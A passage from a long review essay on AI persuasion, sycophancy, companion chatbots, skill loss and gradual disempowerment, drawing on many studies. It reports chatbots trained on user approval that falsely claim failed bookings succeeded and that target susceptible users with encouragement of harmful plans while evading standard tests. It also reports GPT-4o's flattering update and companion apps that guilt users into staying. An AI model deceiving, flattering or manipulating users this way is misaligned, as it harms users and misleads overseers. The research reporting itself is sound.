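The effects would most obviously fail to cancel out if the bias came from an assistant that people already use, since nobody would have to persuade them to open it. If half of all voters used the same assistant and 40% of its effect lasted, it would have to shift them by only one point to match the campaign in the example. Hackenburg and Wagner's team warn that companies that build the best models could influence public debate by deciding which positions those models will argue for.

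A company might do this by accident. In 2024 Yujin Potter and colleagues had 935 registered American voters discuss the presidential candidates with chatbots that had no instructions to persuade anyone. Biden's lead among them grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points. The study measured voting intentions just after the conversations, so much of the shift may have faded. Users might also distrust an assistant once they noticed a political bias, but bias is hard to notice. Only about a fifth of the people who used the openly persuasive book-selling chatbot reported any.

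### Repeated conversations and trusted companions

Barnes's point about people coming back before an effect wears off also changes the calculation. Suppose someone talks to the same chatbot every month, each conversation adds a shift of $s$ points, and a fraction $r$ of the total remains by the next one. After many months, the shift $L$ that remains just before each new conversation settles at:

$$L=r(L+s)\qquad\text{so}\qquad L=\frac{rs}{1-r}=\frac{0.4\times 10}{1-0.4}\approx 6.7\text{ points}$$

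Under these assumptions, a single conversation would leave an effect of 4 points after a month, so regular repetition would make the effect about two-thirds larger and sustain it. The effect would not grow without limit, and it would mostly fade if the conversations stopped. The danger would then come from continuous exposure, which people could escape by ending the conversations.

The assumptions may be wrong in either direction. A chatbot's tenth conversation about rail nationalisation will probably contain fewer new arguments than its first. But if people come to trust the chatbot more each month, later conversations could have larger effects. Hackenburg and Wagner's team say that researchers still need to study repeated conversations.

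They also caution that their persuaders and participants were strangers to each other. A doctor or an old friend might do better than the debating champions, so AI's lead over strangers may not extend to people the listener already trusts. That would reassure someone who gets advice mainly from friends and family, but less so someone whose most trusted adviser is a chatbot, which is the situation that worried Barnes, Burtell and Woodside.

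## Chatbots trained to please, and dependence on them

Companies train chatbots partly on people's reactions to their answers, so a chatbot that someone trusts may have learned to tell people what they like to hear. Sycophancy is the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't need the persuasive skill that the debating experiments measured. For example, a man who asks whether he was right to stop speaking to his sister already has a view, and the chatbot only has to confirm it.

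### How approval turns into flattery

A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing, and then to imitate good answers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the last stage, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, the company scores them, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. Part of the score usually comes from human raters, who compare pairs of responses so that a second model can learn to predict which one they would choose. This prediction is a proxy objective, because it measures what raters choose in a minute or two rather than what would be good for the user.

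Raters can reward agreement without meaning to. A chatbot can sympathise with a woman about her exhausting week without judging that she was right to shout at a colleague. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for optimising chatbots for users' well-being, warns that models trained on affirmation come to treat sympathy and approval as the same.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild preference among raters can grow during training (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard name for the method). Suppose a user has stated a false belief and the model has only two possible replies, one that agrees and one that corrects the user. The model agrees with probability $p$ before this stage and $p'$ after it. Raters prefer the agreeing reply with probability $q$, and $\beta$ measures how hard training pushes towards high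 scores. In this simple case, their model gives:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{\beta}$$

If the model agrees 30% of the time at first, the results are:

| Strength of training ($\beta$) | Agrees, if 60% of raters prefer agreement | Agrees, if 40% of raters prefer agreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 39% | 22% |
| 5 | 76% | 5% |
| 10 | 96% | 1% |

With enough training, even a slight preference among raters, in either direction, determines almost every reply. The formula also shows that training can't create a tendency the model didn't already have, so a model that never agreed with false beliefs would keep correcting them. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that scores often favoured agreement and that the models' behaviour shifted as a result. They propose a small penalty for agreement, calculated to stop sycophancy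 from rising.

Training on approval probably does not fully explain why chatbots agree with users. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 versions of small open models, taken from different stages of training. Models trained only to predict text already shifted towards a wrong answer when the question mentioned that someone believed it, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable stranger. But they mostly kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with later training gave in more often than the model it came from. Learning from human text seems to make models defer to other people's claims, while later training seems to make them back down when a user objects.

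### Models that learned whom to manipulate

A model in training has no information about individual paid raters, so it can learn only what pleases raters in general. Companies can also train on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which are free to collect, and users often reveal a good deal about themselves before giving one. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated the risks of this training in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training, on conversations that another model had rated as a user might.

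In one test, the chatbot tried to book a ticket for the user, but its booking tool failed. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as using a drug again, and responded with approval if the chatbot supported the idea. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them.

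Not everyone in therapy rewards bad advice, so the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to recognise them from the background information it was given and to encourage their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This behaviour maximises approval from such a mixed group. It is also hard to detect, because the model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

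The usual safeguards worked badly. Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the therapy chatbot's scores on safety tests but hardly reduced its harmful behaviour, even when those examples made up three-quarters of the data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data helped more. But in the booking test, the chatbot trained this way no longer lied about successful bookings but steered users away from booking at all.

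Every user in these experiments was simulated. The descriptions of susceptible users often said outright that they were gullible or overdependent, though Williams and colleagues report that the result doesn't depend on telling the model this. Their method rewarded results only one or two turns ahead. When they tried up to ten turns, training became unstable and harm did not clearly increase. The study therefore shows that software can learn targeted manipulation from approval alone, without the long-horizon optimisation that worried Russell, but it doesn't measure how often real users give feedback of this kind.

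A follow-up, *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, November 2026), suggests that the harm takes a different form when the model can't tell users apart. The researchers trained a small model to be empathetic in conversations with simulated users, some of whom secretly wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong. They varied the share of these users from zero to a half. They then showed the model 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were to blame, and compared its answers with the forum's verdicts.

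The original model cleared 34% of the posters whom the forum had found at fault. Training without validation-seekers barely changed this figure, but it rose by three to four points for every ten percentage points of validation-seekers in training. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't as well as before, but it had lowered its standard for taking a poster's side. Asking for honesty helped little. Among posters at fault, the share cleared rose by 11 points when they asked the chatbot to tell them directly if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they didn't ask.

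When Zhang and colleagues trained the model with information about what each user wanted, it mostly went back to targeting, as in the earlier study. Both studies used small models and simulated users. But the later study also tested six usable empathetic chatbots that other teams had released. Compared with the models they were built from, five of the six more often told blameworthy people who had asked for honesty that they were not at fault.

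### GPT-4o in April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update that made GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. Among other changes, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It also said that the model's memory of past chats sometimes made the sycophancy worse. The company has not published an experiment that separates these causes.

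*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation, reports that OpenAI tested several candidates for the update on small groups of users. People preferred the answers of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that HH felt off because it was too eager to flatter and to keep the conversation going. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have settled the matter, and it released HH. Choosing among versions by how often people return can favour a habit-forming model even if nobody trained it to be one. Selection between copies had a similar effect on the news site that Krueger, Maharaj and Leike simulated, where it sped up the change in users' interests.

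Users noticed almost at once that the model praised virtually any idea, and VentureBeat (2025) reported that it had supported delusions. When someone asked as a joke whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday 27 April. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

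The episode is good evidence that companies can quickly reverse a change in a model, at least when the change is obvious and embarrassing. But Sam Altman acknowledged that the restored version, GG, was also rather sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose improvements in science and coding. ChatGPT's default model didn't become noticeably less validating until August, with GPT-5.

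The reporters found nearly 50 people who had a mental health crisis during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. One of those who died was Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who took his own life in April, before the update that OpenAI withdrew. The chatbot had sometimes suggested a crisis line but had also discouraged him from confiding in his family. We can't tell from cases like these how many of the crises would have happened anyway. OpenAI's own count has the same limitation. The company found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, but with so many users, a good number would have such symptoms even without ChatGPT. The transcripts are still evidence that the chatbot sometimes encouraged people who needed someone to disagree with them.

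OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o when it launched GPT-5. Some users complained, partly because they missed the old model's warmth, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. Huiqian Lai, a researcher at Syracuse University, analysed nearly 1,500 posts on X from that week. Free Press Journal reports that over 33% described the chatbot as more than a tool and 22% as a companion, though people who post about losing a chatbot are not typical users.

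OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Some of them responded by building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Their attachment was a mild form of lock-in, since it delayed the removal of a model with known faults by about six months but didn't prevent it. Commercial pressure may be harder to overcome. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a target of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

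### What agreement does to the person who receives it

A chatbot's flattery matters less if people discount it. Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford tested whether they do in a 2026 paper in *Science*. They first found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did, even when those actions involved deceiving someone or breaking the law. They then ran three experiments with a total of 2,405 people.

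In one of these, researchers randomly assigned 800 participants to discuss a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either took their side or challenged them. People who talked to the agreeable version rated themselves about 25% more in the right and were about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also thought its answers were better and were 13% more willing to use it again. They did not find it less objective than the other version, which suggests that many hadn't noticed the flattery.

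These effects are causal, but the researchers measured intentions straight after one conversation and did not check whether anyone later apologised or came back. They also heard only one side of each quarrel, so some participants may have been right to stand firm. The researchers compared two chatbots, and a friend who always takes your side might have much the same effect as the agreeable one.

Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic looked for more serious effects in about 1.5 million real conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from a single week. In their analysis, published in January 2026, they used a model to search for three patterns that could leave people less in charge of their own lives, which they called disempowerment. In the first, the chatbot confirms a false belief, for example that strangers are following the user. In the second, it makes moral judgements for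 the user, such as whether a partner is abusive. In the third, it takes over the user's decisions, for instance by writing messages to a partner that the user sends word for word.

| Pattern | Conversations with severe potential for it |
|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs about reality | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Distorted value judgements | About 1 in 2,100 |
| Distorted actions | About 1 in 6,000 |

Milder forms were much more common, occurring in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. A service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 77,000 of the severe kind in the first row. But most of these conversations only had the potential to disempower someone. The researchers couldn't see what happened to users afterwards, except when users came back and told Claude. A few said they had sent a message Claude wrote and regretted it because the words weren't their own.

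Users gave more thumbs-up ratings than usual to conversations that could disempower them. Ratings fell below average when users appeared to have acted on Claude's judgement or script, but stayed high when they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users give most ratings before the consequences appear, and those with a new false belief may never connect it with any harm. This evidence is observational and comes from one company, but it confirms with real users that approval can reward the behaviour that Williams and his coauthors had simulated.

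Some people do notice flattery and adapt, though they are presumably not the users most at risk. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of users' discussions, found some who had stopped chatting with AI and used it only for practical tasks.

### Companion chatbots and loneliness

Replika, Character.AI and similar apps offer chatbots that act as a friend or partner. In 2025, Julian De Freitas and colleagues reported that talking to an AI companion for 15 minutes reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, and more than watching videos. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark for how chatbots respond to people who are becoming attached to them, cites two other studies that also found they reduced loneliness about as much as human contact did.

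Longer trials are less encouraging. In 2025, Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to talk to a companion chatbot or play word games every day for 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on their social lives or relationships. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) adds that in a follow-up four weeks later, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. This is evidence against the idea that companion chatbots make nearly everyone dependent, but a trial this small could easily miss strong dependence in one user out of fifty.

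Another trial assigned new university students to message a supportive chatbot every day for two weeks, to do the same with a randomly chosen fellow student, or to write a short journal. Only those who messaged a fellow student became clearly less lonely, and that student, unlike a chatbot, could also become a friend.

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published the largest trials, with 3,532 participants, in December 2025. They altered a model's internal activity to make it seek a relationship with users more or less strongly. Participants found moderately relationship-seeking versions the most appealing and became most attached to them. After a month of regular conversations, people showed signs of continuing to want the chatbot, but their psychological and social health had not measurably improved. This combination resembles the addictive features in Allcott's work on phones, though a month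 is too short to tell whether the wanting would last.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a four-week trial that OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran with 981 people and over 300,000 messages. The trial measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text or by voice, and to discuss personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. These assignments had only modest effects. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier, but slightly less dependent on the chatbot, than open-ended ones did. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI had worried most about voice, but that it did not matter.

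The trial's most repeated finding, that the heaviest users ended up the loneliest and most dependent, is only a correlation. Participants chose how long to use the chatbot beyond a short daily minimum, so loneliness may have caused heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether using one for a month is better or worse than not using one.

*Living with AI Companions*, a 2026 study, followed people for longer. It surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, and surveyed 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, apparently because those users spent less time with other people. The researchers adjusted for the 63% who dropped out, but no adjustment can rule out that people whose friendships were already failing turned to the app. Of the 439 who answered both surveys, 108, or about a quarter, had been able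 to give up chatbots altogether by the second.

People who feel less lonely with a companion chatbot can also be dependent on it. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes research that sorted companion users into types, including "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more trouble controlling their use. For someone housebound and widowed, the relief may be worth the dependence. But dependence leaves users vulnerable to changes the company makes. Replika users have described intense grief when the company changed how their companions behaved.

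Companies can exploit this attachment. De Freitas and colleagues found that five of six popular companion apps used emotional manipulation when users said goodbye. The chatbots made users feel guilty, hinted at something they would miss, or described physically holding them back. In experiments, these replies increased engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, mostly because people were curious or annoyed. These replies count as manipulation under both definitions in the first section. Some governments have begun to regulate companion chatbots.

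### Doctors who got used to AI

People can also come to depend on AI because they stop practising what it does for them. The best-known evidence is a study of colonoscopy in Poland. In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021 four Polish clinics introduced AI that highlights suspicious spots on the screen. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

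A study published in 2025 was widely reported as proof that AI had made doctors worse at their jobs. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients afterwards, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

That may be true, but the study was observational, and other things changed between the two periods. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, pointed out that the clinics did far more colonoscopies in the second period, 1,382 against 795, so the doctors may have been tired. Even when the doctors used AI in the second period, they found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than they had achieved without it in the first. Loss of skill could explain this only if it had cancelled out the whole benefit of the AI. A heavier workload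 or a healthier mix of patients would explain it more easily.

Three months is also a short time to forget a skill practised 2,000 times. If AI did cause the decline, perhaps the doctors had got into the habit of waiting for the software to point things out. They could probably regain the habit of searching for themselves faster than they could relearn a forgotten skill, but the researchers did not check whether their results later recovered.

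### Learning with a chatbot

Students are still learning the skills that a chatbot might replace. In a trial by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish secondary school practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some used only their textbooks and notes, some had a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, and some had a version that gave teacher-designed hints without revealing the answers. All then took an exam without AI.

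| Help during practice | Practice problems, compared with no chatbot | Exam without AI, compared with no chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Chatbot that gave hints | 127% better | About the same |

Many pupils with the standard chatbot had just asked for the answer, and they didn't realise that they had learned less. This is strong evidence that a chatbot can interfere with learning and that its design matters. The hints prevented the damage, but they left pupils no better at mathematics, even though their results improved during practice.

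In a study published in 2025, Greg Kestin and colleagues at Harvard compared lessons from an AI tutor, which teachers had carefully prepared, with well-taught classes on the same topics. The 194 physics students learned over twice as much from the tutor, in less time. However, they were tested straight after the lesson, and Harvard physics students may be unusually good at resisting the temptation to let AI do the work for them.

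Adults learning at work can have the same problem as the Turkish pupils. In a trial at Anthropic published in 2026, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of software tools, with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant did not finish significantly faster, and they scored 50% on a quiz afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. *How the effects of AI systems compound in people and society*, by the European think tank CFG, stresses that the programmers who asked the assistant to explain things understood more than those who let it write the code. But the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and the more curious ones might have learned more anyway.

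CFG also cites an MIT study of essay writing as evidence of "cognitive debt", a reduction in brain activity that persisted after people stopped using AI. Only 18 of the study's 54 participants returned for the session that tested whether the reduction persisted, and nine of them had previously written with ChatGPT. Critics have pointed out that these groups are small. The researchers also measured electrical activity in the brain, which is not the same as the ability to write an essay.

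Similar fears about calculators in schools were wrong. In 2003 Aimee Ellington combined 54 studies and found that calculators had not harmed pupils' maths skills, and had improved them when teachers also allowed calculators in tests. But a chatbot can replace more of a pupil's work than a calculator can, because it can also work out what to calculate.

### Whether lost skills come back

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Cognition-Induced Risks in Agentic AI Systems*, claim that the long-term effects of handing mental work to AI are hard to reverse. Their evidence is that people who use chatbots every day report less independent thinking, and that people's brains are less active while they are using chatbots. But neither finding shows whether these effects can be reversed.

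Older research gives some reason for optimism. In 1885 the German psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found that he could relearn lists of syllables faster than he had first learned them, even when he thought he had forgotten them. Psychologists have since found the same for many other skills. Pilots, who have worked with automation for decades, are a closer comparison. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator with the automation turned off. The pilots could still control the aircraft largely as well as before, but they often struggled with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position. If AI has similar effects, people's judgement may fade sooner than their routine technique, and they would need to practise using their judgement deliberately.

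Nobody has yet published a good experiment testing whether people who lose a skill by relying on AI can regain it by practising without AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by over 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says there are early signs that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking. It also says companion apps have tens of millions of users, a small share of whom show increased loneliness. The report treats the long-term effects as largely unknown, which is fair, since most of the trials lasted between an hour and a month.

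People who never acquired a skill would have to learn it from the beginning, probably from someone older. Suppose that from this year every new doctor trains with AI and never learns to work without it, and that a medical career lasts 30 years. In ten years, two-thirds of doctors would still have learned the old way, and in 20 years a third. After 30 years, none would be left to teach the others. The skill would survive only in textbooks and recordings, which are a poor substitute for a teacher when much of the skill lies in knowing where to look.

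Losing a skill because AI does the work matters little if the AI is reliable and always available. Few people worry that most adults can't shoe a horse. The loss matters more if people need the skill to notice the AI's mistakes, because they would also be less able to tell that they had lost anything.

Institutions can bring back a skill if they notice its loss in time. In the late 1990s the United States Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn to navigate by the stars, since satellites did the job better. It resumed the lessons in 2015, after the Navy became worried that an enemy could disable the satellites. Teachers were easy to find, partly because another American academy, for merchant ship officers, had never stopped teaching the subject.

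## The argument from lasting influence to a threat to humanity

In *What failure looks like* (2019), Paul Christiano, then an AI safety researcher at OpenAI, described a world that might never notice what it had lost, whereas the US Navy could see that its officers had stopped learning to navigate by the stars. The first half of his essay, which involves no machine rebellion, starts from the fact that trial and error works very well for goals that are easy to measure over a short time.

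A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because nobody can quickly measure whether the help worked. Christiano expected machine learning to speed up work with quickly measurable results far more than work without them. Society would get better at persuading people, reducing reported crime and raising profits, but not at informing people, preventing crime or making things they are glad to have.

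At first people would repair the measures. If the police reduced reported crime by discouraging complaints, for example, a government could survey victims instead. But as the economy became more complicated, people would need AI to find the flaws in their measures, and they would have to train that AI on something measurable too. Eventually millions of systems would stand in the way of any large reform that lowered their scores. Christiano thought there might never be a moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

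The early stages of Christiano's forecast are already familiar. OpenAI's quick withdrawal of its flattering GPT-4o update was the kind of repair he expected to work for a while. His forecast depends on repairs getting harder more quickly than the repair tools improve. He argued for this but offered no data. AI also helps with repairs. In the experiments on X, for instance, language models did much of the sorting of posts, which researchers could not have done by hand at the same scale.

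(The second half of the essay concerns AI systems that come to seek influence because doing so earned good scores in training. That danger doesn't depend on any change in human behaviour.)

### Why institutions serve people at all

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) extended this kind of story to whole institutions in *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their first premise is that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, shopping and complaining. These systems also can't function without people, so they have to keep people alive, educated and reasonably cooperative. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

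The next premise is that AI could remove this dependence:

| System | Why it has had to serve people | How AI could weaken this |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Labour receives about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% | Companies buy AI labour, and households have less to spend |
| Culture | Ideas need living people to spread them, so ideas that ruin their hosts tend to die out | AI writes, selects and passes on ideas |
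| State | Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse | AI profits provide the taxes, and AI does the paperwork and policing |

The best real-world evidence for the first premise comes from countries that depend on oil revenue. A government that doesn't need its citizens' taxes has less reason to listen to them, and many oil states are autocracies. But political scientists dispute whether oil is the cause. In 2011 Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over long periods and did not find that rising oil income made them less democratic. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it remained one.

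Norway is a reason for hope, because institutions that people built while they were needed may survive once people are no longer needed. But it is only a partial test, because a Norwegian government that wanted to cancel an election would still have needed soldiers and civil servants to cooperate.

Pensioners also complicate the premise. Rich countries spend enormous sums on retired people whose labour they no longer use, largely because retired people vote. People can evidently achieve a good deal through deliberate control, such as voting, without being economically useful. But pensioners also have the support of workers, who love their parents and expect to retire themselves. It's much less clear who would provide that support if nearly everyone were, in effect, retired.

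### The normal-technology objection

Arvind Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor reject the idea that AI will displace people. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, building products with it and reorganising work around those products are separate steps, and that the last is slow. Factories took around forty years to get much benefit from electricity because owners had to redesign the buildings and the jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades too, with people increasingly employed to specify what AI should do and to supervise it.

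They also argue that people may still be able to supervise machines more capable than themselves. Engineers already control powerful machinery with audits, monitoring, restricted permissions and fail-safes. They doubt that careless companies always win. Uber gave up developing self-driving cars after one of its test vehicles killed a pedestrian, and Cruise lost its Californian permit after a serious accident, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

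If they are right, the second premise fails, or at least comes true slowly enough for voters and courts to react. Defenders of the premise can reply that a loss of influence spread over forty years is still a loss, and Kulveit and colleagues explicitly assume no sudden jump in AI's abilities. Consumer software also spreads faster than factory equipment, and ChatGPT reached its present audience in under four years. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that using a product isn't the same as reorganising one's life around it, and they pointed out in 2025 that people who used AI at work used it for only a small share of their hours.

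The self-driving example shows how markets can help prevent accidents, but they are worse at preventing gradual harm. When a car hits someone, the harm is obvious and the company pays for it. If a feed slowly makes a town's politics nastier, hardly anyone can trace the cause, and the company may earn more. Narayanan and Kapoor take such slow harms seriously, including the erosion of trust and the concentration of power, and want to make institutions more resilient to them.

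They disagree with Kulveit and colleagues mainly about whether companies will keep human supervisors. Companies will keep paying people to decide what AI should do as long as people do it better than AI. But if AI becomes better at it, human supervision is an expense that a competitor can cut. Kulveit and colleagues add that governments tax and regulate human labour heavily and AI labour hardly at all, which gives companies another reason to prefer AI. They also expect people to stop training for careers that AI seems likely to take over, so a profession could decline before AI was ready to replace it.

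### Competition and the demand for human control

Many people want a human doctor, an honest assistant and a government they can vote out. One objection is that companies and politicians will compete to supply these things, so any drift away from what people want will correct itself. This objection has some merit. Anthropic advertises that its chatbot has no ads, and OpenAI reversed its flattering update because users mocked it.

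Competition corrects faults that customers can see and dislike, but is much worse at correcting faults they enjoy. For example, people in Myra Cheng's experiments preferred the sycophantic chatbot, so a company that removed the flattery might lose customers to one that didn't. Competition also fails when the harm falls on someone other than the customer.

Consumer demand also depends on consumers having money. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. To illustrate the difference with invented figures, suppose people direct 90% of an economy's spending and AI systems direct the other 10%. Human spending grows by 2% a year and AI-directed spending by 10%. After 60 years, people spend over three times as much as they did at the start, but their share of the total has fallen to 9%, so most of the economy serves AI-directed spending.

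That is relative disempowerment, and many people might accept it. It becomes absolute if AI companies can outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, making necessities unaffordable even in a booming economy. Redistribution could prevent this, as long as the state still wanted to redistribute.

### How one loss could lead to another

Kulveit and colleagues argue in their third main step that the connections between markets, states and public opinion may contain a failure in one of them but can also spread it. States regulate markets, and public opinion restrains states, but the tobacco industry used its profits for decades to influence both legislation and public attitudes to smoking. Fixing a problem in one area can also create one in another. If governments distribute the wealth AI produces, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops depending on them. If governments protect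 people from manipulative AI by deciding what it may tell them, they gain a great deal of power over what people believe.

A company that earns money by holding people's attention can spend that money on lobbying, and it also controls a channel through which voters learn about the lobbying. People who are fond of a companion chatbot may oppose restrictions on it, as some users did when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. AI can also test new slogans, ideologies and entertainments much faster than people can learn to be wary of them. Societies took years to become suspicious of spam email, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that there won't be time to develop the same suspicion of charming digital partners.

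In the extreme version of the argument, AI systems reliably override human judgement. Nothing in the persuasion experiments comes close to that. The rest of the argument depends instead on people continuing to choose, for sensible reasons, the assistant, feed and supplier that suit them best, and finding each proposed restriction more annoying than useful.

Whether losses that reinforce one another would run out of control is a question of size. Imagine that some change directly reduces human influence over the economy, culture and the state by $d$ points each, and that every point lost in one system causes a further loss of $k$ points in each of the other two. The total loss $x$ in each system is then:

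$$x=d+2kx\qquad\text{so}\qquad x=\frac{d}{1-2k}$$

| Strength of the connection ($k$) | Total loss for each point of direct loss |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.25 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 |
| 0.45 | 10 |
| 0.5 or more | No limit, until no influence is left |

Only strong connections cause a runaway loss, though weak ones still make a loss somewhat worse. Kulveit and colleagues describe many possible connections, but neither they nor anyone else has estimated how strong any of them is. The value of $k$ could even be negative, if a loss in one system provokes people to defend the others. Tobacco is also an example of this. Over 40% of American adults smoked in 1965 and fewer than 15% do now, because scientists, campaigners and courts eventually beat a very rich industry. That took several decades, during which millions of smokers died.

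### How people and models learn from each other

Culture could change without any lobbying. Language models are trained on what people write, people pick up ideas and phrases from the models, and the next models are trained on what those people write.

Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot, neuroscientists at University College London, tested one turn of this loop in a study published in December 2024. They briefly showed people sets of twelve faces and asked whether each set was, on average, more sad or more happy. The sets were balanced, but participants had a slight bias and answered "sad" 53% of the time. An AI system trained on their answers did so 65% of the time, because the bias was the easiest pattern to find in otherwise noisy data. New participants answered "sad" about 50% of the time at first, and about 56% of the time after working alongside this system.

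People changed their answer about a third of the time when they disagreed with the AI, but only about a ninth of the time when they disagreed with another person. In groups made up entirely of people, the bias did not grow in this way. An accurate AI improved people's judgements. So the experiment is good evidence that AI can amplify a small human bias and make people more biased in turn, and that this is avoidable. But it concerned ambiguous faces, about which nobody has firm opinions, and the researchers did not train a second AI on the new answers to see whether the bias kept growing.

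Something similar seems to be happening in ordinary speech. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development analysed more than 700,000 hours of academic talks and podcasts. They found that after ChatGPT's release, speakers abruptly began to use more of the words that it uses especially often, such as "delve" and "meticulous". Some speakers may have been reading scripts that ChatGPT wrote, though that is less likely in a conversational podcast. This change in vocabulary is harmless, and people have always picked up words from what they read, but opinions could spread in the same way.

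The evidence on how AI affects ideas comes from smaller experiments. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked about 300 people to write very short stories, some with ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were more creative, particularly those by the less creative writers, so each writer had a good reason to accept the help. But these stories also resembled one another more, which made the collection as a whole duller.

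Dhruv Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that AI writing suggestions made Indian participants' essays more like American ones. Vishakh Padmakumar and He He found that essays became more alike when people wrote with a model trained on human feedback, but not with one trained only to predict text. This suggests that the cause is the later training on human feedback, which companies could change.

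Only one of these experiments directly tested whether the effects last. Qinghan Liu and colleagues gave half of 61 students ChatGPT for several days of creative tasks. Its benefit to their creativity disappeared as soon as they had to work without it, but their ideas were still unusually similar 30 days later. With so few students, the result should be replicated before anyone relies on it.

Even a lasting pull towards the average would not make everyone identical. In a simple model, people move a fraction $a$ of the way towards the average view each year, which shrinks the variance of their views, $v$, while their own experiences add new variance $u$:

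$$v_{\text{next}}=(1-a)^2v+u\qquad\text{which settles at}\qquad v=\frac{u}{1-(1-a)^2}$$

If AI doubled the pull from 5% to 10% a year, variance would fall by about half and then stop falling. To eliminate variety, AI would also have to stop people from having new experiences of their own, or from trusting those experiences.

### The lock-in hypothesis

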